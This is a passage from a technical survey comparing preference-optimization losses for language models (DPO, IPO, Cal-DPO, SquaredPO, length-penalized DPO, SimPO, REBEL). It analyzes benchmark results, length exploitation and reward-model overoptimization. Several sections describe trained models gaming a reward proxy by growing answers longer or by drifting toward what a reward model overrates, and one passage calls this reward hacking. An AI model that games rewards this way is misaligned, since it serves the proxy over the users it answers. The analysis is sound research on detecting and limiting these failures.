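During training on UltraFeedback and on Reddit summaries, the log-ratio of the preferred responses fell below zero under DPO but stayed positive and kept increasing under Cal-DPO. Xiao and colleagues also trained Pythia 2.8B with several methods and asked GPT-4 to compare the answers with those of the supervised fine-tuned model. Two of the other methods, DPO+NLL and CPO, include a term that directly rewards a high likelihood for the preferred response. DPOP instead adds a penalty to keep that likelihood high relative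 to the reference policy.

| Method | Win rate, Reddit summaries | Win rate, HH-RLHF dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.2% | 69.3% |
| IPO | 72.2% | 63.2% |
| DPO+NLL | 69.4% | 65.3% |
| DPOP | 73.0% | 68.8% |
| CPO | 73.1% | 72.3% |
| Cal-DPO | 75.6% | 73.5% |

Cal-DPO did best on both datasets, but simpler anchors gave mixed results. DPO+NLL did worse than plain DPO on both, while CPO did better. Shi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by adding a likelihood term to DPO at four different weights. The term had little effect on win probability when it barely changed the likelihood, and it could also raise the likelihood too far.

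The most direct evidence for a squared loss comes from Cal-IPO, which adds the same two terms to IPO. Xiao and colleagues report that it outperformed IPO on the HH-RLHF dialogues. The improvement may not come entirely from the anchor, because Cal-IPO also contains a second squared loss on ρ with its own target.

Anchors may matter most for skills that the preference data do not cover. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Xiao and colleagues' 7B starting model scored 28.1%. After training on UltraFeedback, it scored 21.8% with DPO, 27.1% with IPO and 34.9% with Cal-DPO. Jiang, Huang and Wei fine-tuned Mistral 7B partly on mathematics and then trained it on HH-RLHF preferences. Its GSM8K accuracy fell from 64.8% to 58.9% with DPO and 58.5% with IPO. Their method, which includes a likelihood term on the earlier fine-tuning data, reached 67.1%. That term trains the model on mathematics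 again, so it does more than hold probabilities in place. IPO's finite target did not protect accuracy better than DPO did in this test.

Yan and colleagues change the logistic loss by giving the two responses separate coefficients, so that it depends on β₊u − β₋v instead of βρ. When β₊ is larger than β₋, lowering both log-ratios equally raises the loss, whereas it leaves the standard loss unchanged. On mathematics problems, this variant outperformed DPO, IPO and SLiC. On poem writing, with β₊ = 0.1, reducing β₋ below about 0.08 brought no consistent further improvement.

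SquaredPO, introduced by Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, also uses coefficients that vary. They show that the DPO loss can equally be derived from an objective whose penalty covers only the responses in the data. If some response outside the data has at least as high a reward as those in the data, the optimum of that objective gives every response in the data at most 1/e, or 37%, of its reference probability. They replace the KL divergence with a penalty that is smallest when a response keeps its reference probability. The resulting loss is still logistic, despite the name SquaredPO, but it multiplies each log-ratio by βπ_ref/π instead of β. The coefficient therefore becomes ten times as large when a response falls to a tenth of its reference probability.

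Pipano and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on Reddit summaries at β = 0.01 and used GPT-4 to compare the trained model's summaries with the starting model's.

| Epochs | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

Under DPO, 99.6% of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first epoch went on losing it in each of the next three, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO. SquaredPO prevented the collapse, but its summaries were barely better than the starting model's at any point. There was no comparison at equal KL divergence, so the result could mean either that SquaredPO makes better use of the data or that it just keeps the model close to where it began.

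Drawing preference pairs from the model being trained may also help. Yan and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems using either such pairs or pairs from outside sources. With its own responses, a 13B model increased its share of answers earning the top score from 32.2% to 37.1%. With outside responses, the share fell to 26.8%. A 33B model improved by 3.0 points with its own responses and by 2.1 points with outside ones. Pairs sampled from the model cover the answers it is likely to give, whose probabilities matter most. However, these runs used DPO, so they did not test the benefit for a squared loss.

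## Exploiting length

With both IPO and DPO, a model can widen its margin on many preference pairs just by making long responses more likely, because annotators tend to prefer the longer response and a response's log-ratio is a sum over its tokens. In published comparisons, IPO models have often written longer answers than DPO models, so a finite target margin does not reliably curb length exploitation. The target slows the growth in length only to the extent that it keeps the whole model near its starting point. In experiments with DPO, penalizing length directly produced better answers than strengthening the regularization, at the same length.

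### Margins as sums over tokens

A response's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. The margin is therefore a difference between two sums:

ρ = Σ log[π(token)/π_ref(token)] over the preferred response − the same sum over the rejected response

Dividing by the reference policy's probabilities corrects for the low total probability of long texts, but it does not stop small changes from adding up over a long response. Suppose the rejected response keeps its probability, so the preferred response has to supply all of IPO's 5-nat target at τ = 0.1.

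| | 50-token response | 500-token response |
|---|---|---|
| Total target of 5 nats: change needed per token | 0.1 nats (10.5% more likely) | 0.01 nats (1% more likely) |
| Average target of 0.1 nats per token: total change | 5 nats | 50 nats |

A 500-token response can reach the target margin with a tenth of the per-token change that a 50-token response needs. The model can even reach the target without learning anything about quality. If the preferred response has 500 tokens and the rejected one has 50, raising the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01 nats increases the margin by 4.5 nats.

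Averaging over tokens removes this shortcut, since both averages rise by 0.01 and their difference is zero. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, uses these averages in DPO with β = 5. This is like using a smaller β for longer responses, since each nat of total log-ratio is multiplied by 5/50 = 0.1 in a 50-token response and by 0.01 in a 500-token one. Averaging also loosens the bound on whole responses, as the second row of the table shows.

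### How little movement a longer answer needs

A model can make its answers longer by lowering the probability of the token that ends a response. Suppose a model stops with probability 1/80 at every position, so its responses average 80 tokens. Halving this probability doubles the average length to 160. The log-probability of each token that continues the response rises by 0.0063 nats. The log-probability of the end token falls by 0.69 nats, but this happens in both responses of a preference pair, so it cancels in the margin. If the preferred response is 4 tokens longer, the margin grows by 0.025 nats. The KL divergence from the starting model is 0.3 nats, far below the tens of nats that earlier experiments measured after DPO training.

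In the same example, averaging reduces the incentive but does not remove it. With summed log-ratios, halving the stopping probability adds 2.8 nats to the margin between a 500-token preferred response and a 50-token rejected one, more than half of a 5-nat target. With averages, it still adds 0.013 nats per token, an eighth of a 0.1-nat target, because the drop in the end token's log-probability is averaged over more tokens in the longer response.

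The push toward longer responses comes from the preference data. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) reports response lengths in two standard datasets. In HH-RLHF, preferred responses average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In the Reddit summaries, the averages are 37.9 and 35.2. These differences are small compared with the variation between responses. In HH-RLHF, the standard deviation of response length is about 74 tokens.

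A rough calculation suggests how far each loss would exploit such a difference if length were the only feature that the model could use. Let s be the gain per continuing token, Δ the difference in length between the preferred and the rejected response, and T the target margin. A squared loss averages (sΔ − T)² over the pairs and is smallest at

s = T · E[Δ]/E[Δ²]

If the two lengths in each HH-RLHF pair vary independently, s is about 0.00036 times the target T. The same formula applies to DPO with T = 2/β, because the margins are small and the logistic loss is nearly quadratic near zero.

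| Loss | T (nats) | Average length at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 80 tokens |
| IPO, τ = 0.1 | 5 | 93 tokens |
| IPO, τ = 0.025 | 20 | 186 tokens |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 20 | 186 tokens |

DPO has no finite target, but it has a finite optimum here because the rejected response is the longer one in many pairs, and these pairs push toward shorter responses. IPO at τ = 0.1 lengthens responses less than DPO does because its regularization is stronger, and the difference disappears once the two parabolas have the same minimum. The lengths of two answers to the same prompt are probably correlated, which would make Δ less variable and strengthen the push toward length under both losses.

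### Length under DPO, with and without a penalty

Park and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on both datasets at β = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, then sampled 256 answers from each model. The answers were about twice as long on average as those in the datasets, and smaller β gave longer answers. The models therefore went far beyond the modest preference for length in their training data.

The researchers then derived a version of DPO with a length penalty, often called R-DPO. They subtract α|y| from the reward in the RLHF objective, where |y| is the number of tokens, and repeat DPO's derivation. The loss becomes

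−log σ(βρ + α|y_w| − α|y_l|)

When the preferred response is longer, the length term accounts for part of the preference, so the gradient pushes the model less strongly to widen the margin. At α = 0.01, a preferred response that is 100 tokens longer adds 1 to the argument of σ. At the start of training, this lowers the pair's weight in the gradient from 0.5 to 0.27. If the preferred response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73.

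The penalty brought the models' answers much closer in length to those of the supervised fine-tuned model. When GPT-4 compared the answers with the preferred responses in the datasets, the penalty slightly raised the win rate on HH-RLHF and slightly lowered it on the summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. GPT-4 tends to favor long answers, so a similar win rate with much shorter ones probably means that their quality improved.

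Some penalized runs with a small β produced answers as short as those of unpenalized runs at β = 0.5. The penalized runs had a higher KL divergence, yet their win rates were higher by close to 20% on HH-RLHF and 15% on the summaries. Restricting all movement away from the reference policy therefore controlled length but also limited other improvements. IPO's finite target would presumably do the same if it worked only by keeping the model close to that policy, but Park and colleagues tested only DPO.

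Park and colleagues also followed two HH-RLHF runs at β = 0.1 for two epochs, one with a length penalty and one without. Without the penalty, answers grew to almost twice the length of the supervised fine-tuned model's within the first 10% of an epoch. The win rate peaked at that point, while length and KL divergence kept rising. With the penalty, the win rate improved throughout training. The final penalized model beat the unpenalized one, though its answers were little more than half as long and its KL divergence was less than 40% as large. The researchers suggest that the unpenalized model gained quickly from length, helped by the judge's bias toward longer answers, and then failed to learn subtler features of good answers.

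### Implicit reward and length

Park and colleagues examined how DPO's implicit reward varies with length to find out what drives the growth in length. The reward had little or no correlation with length on responses from the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on the models' own answers. They conclude that the preference for length emerges mainly on responses unlike the training data.

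Rafailov and colleagues extended this analysis to Pythia models of three sizes. They sampled answers to held-out prompts and fitted the regression

log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = γ|y| + error

for each model size and checkpoint. Length explained much more of the variance in the 1B model than in the 2.8B and 6.9B models. It also explained more when the KL budget was tight. The researchers' hypothesis is that a model with limited capacity, or little room to move, relies on simple features such as length. The stopping example fits this account, since doubling the average length there cost only 0.3 nats. It also suggests that strong regularization may leave length exploitation in place while ruling out changes that need more movement.

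These regressions are less direct evidence of length exploitation than output lengths are, because the log-ratios of sampled answers tend to grow with length in any model that has moved from its reference policy, even one with no preference for long answers. At each position, the expected log-ratio of a token sampled from the trained model is the KL divergence between its next-token distribution and the reference policy's, which is never negative. For responses taken from a dataset, the expected log-ratio can be negative, which may partly explain why Park and colleagues found so little correlation there.

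Rafailov and colleagues also tested whether the length penalty prevents overoptimization. They trained Pythia 2.8B on Reddit summaries with and without it, and the win rate rose and then fell with KL in both cases. The penalized model did better than the standard model after a correction for length, but worse at low KL. They conclude that the penalty changes the trade-off between KL and win rate but does not remove overoptimization, and may even worsen it. The steady improvement that Park and colleagues saw came from one setting on HH-RLHF, so it may not hold for other data or values of β. Length accounts for at most part of the decline in quality.

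### Answer lengths under DPO and IPO

The AlpacaEval benchmark uses a language model as judge, and *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction for the judge's bias toward long answers. As *RainbowPO* (2024) describes it, a logistic regression predicts the judge's choice from the instruction, the model and the difference in length between the two answers. The length-controlled win rate is the average predicted preference with the effect of that difference removed. The correction raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, from 0.93 to 0.98.

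The length-controlled win rate still depends somewhat on length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) varied the length that one model was told to write, and the model's length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%.

In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) report lengths and both kinds of win rate for DPO and IPO, tuning the settings separately for each. They fine-tuned the "Base" models themselves before training them on UltraFeedback. For the "Instruct" models, they started from released chat models, sampled new responses from them and ranked these with a reward model. The last row of the table comes from a repeat with a stronger reward model. GPT-4 Turbo was both the judge and the opponent.

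| Model | Length: start | Length: DPO | Length: IPO | DPO win rate, raw / length-controlled | IPO win rate, raw / length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Base | 914 | 1,477 | 1,380 | 12.5% / 15.1% | 9.4% / 11.8% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1,676 | 1,808 | 2,024 | 24.9% / 26.8% | 20.3% / 20.3% |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 1,082 | 1,585 | 1,856 | 15.5% / 18.2% | 14.2% / 14.4% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 1,920 | 1,883 | 1,983 | 37.9% / 40.3% | 35.6% / 35.6% |
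| Llama 3 8B Instruct, stronger reward model | 1,920 | 2,000 | 1,830 | 47.5% / 48.2% | 42.4% / 46.8% |

IPO's answers were longer than DPO's in three of the four original settings. Controlling for length widened DPO's lead in all four, so IPO's extra length did not reflect better answers. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 technical questions, IPO's answers were longer in all four settings, by 5% to 43%. When the stronger reward model ranked the responses, DPO's answers were longer on both benchmarks. Changing only the labels was therefore enough to change which loss gave longer answers.

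Newer measurements are also mixed. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) reports answer lengths on Arena-Hard. DPO shortened a supervised fine-tuned model's answers from an average of 1,254 tokens to 921, and IPO shortened them to 675. For a chat model that averaged 580 tokens, DPO reduced the average to 533 and IPO to 546. Preference training therefore does not always lengthen answers. DPO had the higher win rate for both models, so shorter answers under IPO are not necessarily better.

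Neither set of results compares the losses at equal KL, so differences in how far the policies moved from the reference model could hide a direct effect of the target on length. Still, if IPO's finite target reliably protected against length exploitation, IPO should not have produced the longer answers so often.

IPO may produce longer answers because the two losses weight pairs differently. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) examined 1,000 random pairs during DPO training and found higher losses where the preferred response was the longer one. Such pairs then dominate training and encourage verbosity. Although long responses gain margin easily, the higher losses make sense if responses are losing probability. If every token in both responses has lost 0.05 nats, a pair with a 200-token preferred response and a 100-token rejected one has a margin of −5 nats, while a pair with the lengths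 swapped has a margin of +5.

At β = 0.1, DPO gives these pairs gradient weights of 0.62 and 0.38. At τ = 0.1, IPO's slope is −20 for the pair that favors the longer response and zero for the pair that favors the shorter one, which is already at the target of 5 nats. A close target can therefore make the imbalance worse. With a target of 50 nats, the slopes are −110 and −90, and the relative imbalance is smaller than DPO's.

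### What averaging over tokens changes

Meng and colleagues' SimPO averages log-probabilities over tokens, drops the reference policy and keeps a logistic loss. On held-out responses, the rank correlation between length and average log-probability per token was 0.34 for SimPO, 0.59 for DPO and 0.82 for SimPO without averaging. DPO's reference policy evidently corrects some of the length bias, but less than averaging does.

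The effect on actual answers was less uniform. Removing the averaging from SimPO lengthened Mistral Base's AlpacaEval answers from 1,868 to 2,345 but shortened Mistral Instruct's from 2,193 to 2,067. On Arena-Hard, it lengthened both models' answers. Win rates fell on both benchmarks.

Adding averaging to DPO helped only one of the two Mistral models. The length-controlled win rate rose from 15.1% to 21.0% for Mistral Base but fell from 26.8% to 21.7% for Mistral Instruct. Meng and colleagues note that preferred responses are much longer than rejected ones in the Base data, while the two have similar lengths in the Instruct data. Averaging seems to help when there is a strong length bias to correct. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) instead reduces the influence of length on the likelihoods in the DPO loss, and reports answers 10% to 40% shorter and better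 performance.

Averaging also changes what IPO's target means. *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) compared several losses on questions about stories that a Llama 3 8B model had already been trained on. The preferred response was a reference answer, and the rejected one was the model's own answer, which was often longer and, in about two thirds of pairs, factually correct. Any length bias in such pairs favors short answers. At the same learning rate, DPO's accuracy peaked at 56.0% and ended at 54.6%, while IPO's peaked at 55.7% and ended at 46.0%. Neither exceeded the model's accuracy before preference training, which was 56.2%. By the end, IPO's answers averaged 19 words, while the preferred answer in the paper's example pair has 76.

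Yamamoto and Kawahara attribute late declines in accuracy to too much training rather than to the loss. For IPO, the target may also have contributed. Their implementation averaged log-likelihoods over tokens and used a regularization strength of 0.1, which sets a target of 5 nats per token. To reach it through the preferred response alone, the model would have to make each token in that response about 148 times as likely on average. The target was almost certainly out of reach, so IPO's gradient would have stayed near full strength, while DPO's could fade. A developer who switches from sums to averages without rescaling τ therefore loses the protection the finite target was supposed to give.

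SamPO, a variant of DPO that computes the margin from an equal number of randomly chosen tokens in each response, reached 57.3%. Its answers shrank to two words, the label and the letter of the chosen option, so equalizing the token counts did not keep the model from learning the shorter style.

### Training on deliberately biased pairs

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, controlled the length bias directly. They trained an oracle reward model on human preferences between Reddit summaries and used it to relabel the pairs. They then drew seven training sets of 30,000 relabeled pairs each. The share of pairs in which the longer summary won ranged from 20% to 80% across the sets. They trained small PaLM 2 models on each set for 10,000 steps, about five passes over the data, and scored new summaries with the oracle.

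The experiment compared DPO and IPO with reward distillation, which, like REBEL, uses a squared loss to fit the margin to the difference between two reward-model scores. The researchers trained the reward model on the same biased pairs. Another version used five reward models trained on subsets with different length biases. For each small batch of pairs, it fit the margin to the scores from whichever reward model best matched the policy, and it added a KL penalty to keep the policy near its starting point.

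Every method improved on the supervised fine-tuned model at every level of bias. When the longer summary was preferred at most half the time, all the distillation methods scored significantly higher than both DPO and IPO, and the version with five reward models did particularly well. When the longer summary was preferred more than 60% of the time, distillation from a single reward model did best. IPO was thus less robust than distillation, even though it has a finite target and both use a squared loss. The obvious difference is that IPO assigns the same target to every pair, while a reward model can assign a small target to a pair whose responses are almost equally good.

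The oracle used to measure quality favors long summaries because it learned from human preferences that do. Fisch and colleagues regard the sets that favor short summaries as the harder test, because the training data there conflict with the oracle. A high score on the sets that favor long summaries could partly reflect extra length. The best regularization strength, β for DPO and τ for IPO, was smaller under both losses when the data favored longer summaries more.

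## REBEL and other losses that regress on reward scores

IPO gives every preference pair the same target margin, while REBEL bases each pair's target on a reward model's scores. In summarization experiments by Gao and colleagues, who introduced REBEL, REBEL beat a logistic method that drew its training pairs the same way. But the logistic method used only which response scored higher, not by how much. In experiments that gave both kinds of loss the same scores, the squared loss showed no advantage.

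### One round of REBEL

Each round starts from the current model, π_t, which also serves as the reference policy for that round. The algorithm takes a batch of prompts and samples two responses, y and y′, to each of them. (The second response can also come from another source, such as a fixed dataset.) A reward model scores both, and Δr is the score of y minus the score of y′. The model then trains on the batch to minimize

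(ρ/η − Δr)²

where ρ is the margin of y over y′ relative to π_t. The trained model becomes the reference policy for the next round, which begins with fresh samples.

The target, ρ = ηΔr, comes from the same algebra as DPO, with a penalty of 1/η per nat of KL divergence from π_t. A model that fitted this margin for every possible pair would be the exact optimum for the round, but real models fit it only approximately. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that for a restricted model, minimizing the squared error and maximizing the penalized reward can lead to different policies. The squared error averages over responses from the model that generated the samples, whereas the penalized reward averages over responses from the model in training. REBEL limits this mismatch by drawing new samples each round.

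Gao and colleagues prove that the average reward of the best model from T rounds is lower than a comparison policy's by at most a term proportional to 1/√T plus one proportional to √(Cε). Here ε is the mean squared error of the regression, and C is the largest ratio of a response's probability under the comparison policy to its probability under the distribution that supplies y′. The bound covers only the reward that the algorithm receives, so when a reward model supplies the reward, the bound applies to that model's scores, which can be high for poor answers.

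Replacing the reference policy has a benefit that does not depend on the squared loss. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a problem in which the starting model needs at most six attempts on average to produce a best response. Ordinary policy-gradient training raises the average reward but at first makes the best response exponentially rare, and recovering it takes exponentially many steps. A KL penalty toward the starting model does not prevent this, because the penalty has to be weak for the model to get close to the optimum. With a new reference policy in each round, the penalty can be strong without limiting where the model ends up. For a simplified class of models, Huang and colleagues prove that an on-policy version of REBEL and variants of PPO with reference resets avoid this failure.

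### A target that varies and accumulates

With η = 1, REBEL's target is 0.1 nats for a pair whose scores differ by 0.1 and 4 nats for a pair whose scores differ by 4. IPO at τ = 0.1 would set a target of 5 nats for both. Pairs with nearly equal scores therefore have little influence under REBEL. However, the target is bounded only if the reward is. The reward model in the summarization experiments was unbounded, and its validation scores ranged from −6.81 to 7.31, so a single round could set a target of about 14 nats for one pair.

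As with IPO when its reference policy is replaced during training, a finite target in each round does not bound the margin over a whole run. Under REBEL, n perfectly fitted rounds produce a total margin of nηΔr relative to the original model. In their summarization runs, Gao and colleagues limited this growth by subtracting a penalty from the reward:

r(x, y) = RM(x, y) − γ log[π_t(y|x)/π_0(y|x)]

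RM is the reward model's score and π_0 is the original model. Let m be the total margin of one response over another, and ΔRM the difference in their scores. A perfectly fitted round changes m to m + η(ΔRM − γm), so m stops growing at ΔRM/γ. At their setting of γ = 0.05, this limit is 20 nats per point of score difference.

| Perfectly fitted rounds (η = 1, ΔRM = 1) | Total margin without the penalty (nats) | Total margin with γ = 0.05 (nats) |
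|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 19.9 |

This limit is the margin of the ordinary RLHF optimum with β = 0.05, not a result of the squared loss, so PPO with the same KL coefficient has the same limit.

Errors in the reward model pass directly into the target, so a closer fit to the target reproduces them more accurately. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025), which extends REBEL, points out that the reward function is not the one the annotators used and can be considered noisy. If the reward model overrates a certain kind of summary by half a point, then at γ = 0.05 the limiting margin in favor of such summaries is 10 nats too large, which multiplies their odds by about 22,000.

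### Summaries from the model's own samples

Gao and colleagues trained Pythia models on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries used in many of the earlier experiments. Their main comparison was with iterative DPO. Like REBEL, it samples two responses from the current model, scores them and updates the reference policy, but it applies DPO's logistic loss to a binary label for the higher-scoring response. Ordinary offline DPO trained on the fixed preference dataset instead. GPT-4 compared 600 summaries from each model with human-written ones, and the results are averages over three random seeds.

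| Model | Method | Win rate | Reward-model score | KL from original model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | Offline DPO | 42.7% | 0.10 | 29.6 |
| Pythia 1.4B | Iterative DPO | 47.2% | 1.73 | 29.7 |
| Pythia 1.4B | PPO | 51.7% | 1.74 | 29.3 |
| Pythia 1.4B | REBEL | 55.1% | 1.84 | 32.6 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Offline DPO | 53.7% | 2.40 | 64.3 |
| Pythia 2.8B | Iterative DPO | 63.1% | 2.37 | 28.1 |
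| Pythia 2.8B | PPO | 67.4% | 2.37 | 27.2 |
| Pythia 2.8B | REBEL | 70.2% | 2.44 | 29.0 |

REBEL led iterative DPO by 7.9 points for the smaller model and 7.1 for the larger one. The standard deviation across seeds was about 1.4 points, so these leads are unlikely to be due to chance. REBEL's KL was slightly higher in both cases.

REBEL and iterative DPO differ in their labels as well as their loss. Two samples from the same model are often about equally good, but iterative DPO's binary label is the same whether one leads by 0.01 points or by 3. PPO offers a rough check because it uses the full scores without fitting the margin by squared loss. It closed 57% of the gap between iterative DPO and REBEL at 1.4B and 61% at 2.8B. PPO also differs from iterative DPO in other ways, but these results suggest that much of REBEL's lead came from the more detailed scores. At 6.9B, REBEL won 78.1% of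 comparisons, against published figures of 77.6% for PPO and 77.9% for RLOO (a simpler policy-gradient method) with four samples per prompt.

Iterative DPO may also have had a limit on its total margin, since its listed settings include the same KL coefficient of 0.05. If the score used to label each pair includes the KL penalty, the label flips once the pair's total margin exceeds 20 nats per point of difference in reward score, and further training then narrows the margin. In that case, the experiment would compare two methods with the same long-run limit.

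The paper's formula for iterative DPO appears to contain a misprint. It multiplies the logarithm by the sign of the score difference, but the sign should multiply the margin inside the logistic function. As printed, the loss would have no lower bound on pairs whose first response scored worse, and training would widen these margins with increasing force. The experiments presumably used the correct loss, because the comparison would otherwise be unfair to iterative DPO.

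### A high reward score with a low win rate

The 2.8B offline DPO model nearly matched REBEL's reward-model score, but its win rate was 16.5 points lower and its KL was more than twice as high, which resembles overoptimization. Length exploitation probably contributed little, because the experiment capped summaries at 53 tokens.

But offline DPO never optimized this reward model's score. It may have reached a high score because the reward model also learned from human preferences between summaries and shares some of DPO's errors. A final checkpoint also cannot show whether the win rate was higher earlier in training. The pattern did not appear at 1.4B, where offline DPO had a much lower reward-model score than REBEL and a similar KL.

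REBEL and offline DPO also differ in more than the loss. Offline DPO trained on fixed responses in batches of 64, while REBEL trained on fresh samples in batches of 512 and applied a penalty to those samples. Iterative DPO shares these features with REBEL but keeps the logistic loss. Its win rate was 9.4 points higher than offline DPO's, which is more than half of the 16.5-point gap between offline DPO and REBEL, and its KL was slightly below REBEL's. Fresh samples and the penalty on them can therefore explain the whole difference in KL without a squared loss.

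### The effect of η

Gao and colleagues also varied η for the 2.8B model.

| η | KL from original model (nats) | Win rate | Reward-model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10.4 | 55.5% | 1.37 |
| 0.7 | 14.2 | 59.9% | 1.60 |
| 1.0 | 29.0 | 70.2% | 2.44 |
| 2.0 | 16.9 | 62.5% | 1.76 |

Doubling η from 1 to 2 doubles the target in each round, yet KL fell from 29.0 to 16.9 nats, so the size of the target did not determine how far the model moved. A larger η also makes the gradient smaller, but AdamW should cancel most of that effect. With only four settings, ordinary variation between runs may also contribute.

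When the four results are ordered by KL instead of η, REBEL's win rate rises steadily, with no sign of overoptimization up to 29 nats. Interpolation puts it at about 70% at 28.1 nats, where iterative DPO reached 63.1%, so REBEL still leads at equal KL. That lead is sensitive to tuning, since REBEL would have done worse than iterative DPO at any of the other three values of η. The paper lists only one β for iterative DPO, 0.05.

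Another test tracked REBEL and PPO during training at 2.8B. REBEL reached higher reward-model scores at a higher KL, but by the end the two methods were similar on both. When the researchers sorted one final checkpoint's summaries by their divergence from the original model, REBEL scored higher than PPO among those with small divergence but needed larger divergence to reach the highest scores. These results measure how efficiently each method raises the reward-model score, not whether the summaries improved as much as the score did.

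The image experiments have the same limitation. REBEL and PPO were each used to train an image generator to score higher on a model that predicts aesthetic ratings, with the names of 45 animals as prompts. REBEL's score rose faster at first, but the two ended at a similar level. With both methods, the generator's images changed from plain pictures to artistic drawings, the kind of image that the predictor rates highest. A user who wanted an ordinary picture of a cat might consider this reward hacking.

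### Three rounds with Llama 3

For chat, Gao and colleagues sampled five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt from Llama 3 8B Instruct. ArmoRM, a public reward model, scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed a pair. REBEL's first round and DPO trained on the same pairs. REBEL then ran for two more rounds with newly generated responses.

| Model | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, raw | Arena-Hard |
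|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.9% | 22.6% | 22.3 |
| DPO | 44.9% | 41.6% | 34.0 |
| REBEL, round 1 | 48.3% | 41.8% | 34.5 |
| REBEL, round 2 | 50.0% | 48.5% | 30.4 |
| REBEL, round 3 | 49.7% | 48.1% | 30.0 |

After the first round, REBEL led DPO by 3.4 points on the length-controlled measure and by almost nothing on the other two. The researchers attribute the advantage to the reward differences, which DPO did not use.

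The finite target can hardly have contributed, because η was one million in that round. ArmoRM's scores are small numbers. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, the average scores of the models that Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) tested lay between 0.12 and 0.20. If the best and worst responses differed by 0.02, the target was 20,000 nats. An identity in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic* (2026) helps to show what such a loss does. Applied to REBEL, it means that minimizing the squared loss is equivalent to maximizing

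Δr · ρ − ρ²/(2η)

The first term widens each margin in proportion to the difference in score, and the second restrains it. At a margin of 50 nats, with Δr = 0.02 and η = 10⁶, the first term is 1 and the second is about 0.001. REBEL's loss in the first round was therefore practically linear and gave more weight to pairs with larger score differences, and only the end of training limited the margins.

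The second round used η = 10⁴ and the third η = 100, which correspond to targets of 200 and 2 nats for the same score difference. These runs also omitted the penalty for moving away from the original model. The Arena-Hard score fell by 4.1 points in the second round and barely changed in the third, when the target was much smaller. Gao and colleagues suspect overfitting to the training dataset. The drop is also consistent with overoptimization of ArmoRM, since AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard scores moved in opposite directions in the second round. The results can't distinguish between these explanations because they don't include KL values or ArmoRM scores for each round.

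A chat experiment with OpenChat-3.5 used η = 1 and γ = 0.05. REBEL raised the length-controlled win rate from 12.2% to 17.3%, while the raw rate rose only from 11.7% to 12.8%. The improvement therefore did not come from longer answers. The experiment compared REBEL with APA, another reinforcement learning algorithm, rather than with a logistic loss.

### The same scores under two losses

Gao and colleagues leave open whether a logarithmic loss would work better than a squared one. Testing this requires a logistic loss that can use graded scores. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, obtain one by replacing DPO's certain label with a probability. If η times the score difference is b, the first response counts as preferred with probability σ(b), and the loss is

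−σ(b) log σ(βρ) − σ(−b) log σ(−βρ)

This loss and the squared loss (βρ − b)² are both smallest at βρ = b, so a loss doesn't have to be squared to have a finite target. DPO is the logistic case with b = ∞, and IPO is the squared case with b = ½.

The two graded losses share a target but still differ in the strength of their gradients. At the start of training, the squared loss has ten times the slope for a pair with b = 10 as for a pair with b = 1. For the soft-label logistic loss, the ratio is only about two, so a few extreme scores cannot dominate the update. But the logistic loss is nearly flat around a distant target, so the squared loss would be better there by Agarwal and colleagues' argument about curvature.

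The researchers trained Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and treated the scores from a 340-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. For each prompt, the preferred response was the highest-scoring sample from the starting model, and the rejected one was a random sample. They tuned each method separately and measured how often the reward model scored its answers higher than the starting model's. The first column of win rates below is for new prompts from the same source as the training data.

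| Model | Loss | Labels | Win rate, similar prompts | Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | DPO | Binary | 70.5% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | Soft-label logistic | Graded | 69.1% | 72.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | Squared | Graded | 63.3% | 62.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | DPO | Binary | 81.7% | 82.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | Soft-label logistic | Graded | 78.7% | 80.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | Squared | Graded | 72.1% | 73.7% |

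With the same responses and scores, the squared loss did 6 to 10 points worse than the soft-label logistic loss at both sizes. Graded labels did not help the logistic loss, since DPO did about as well with binary ones. This may be partly because the preferred response was always the best of several, so few pairs were near-ties, where a binary label is most misleading. Each of REBEL's summarization pairs consisted of two ordinary samples, so graded scores probably matter more there.

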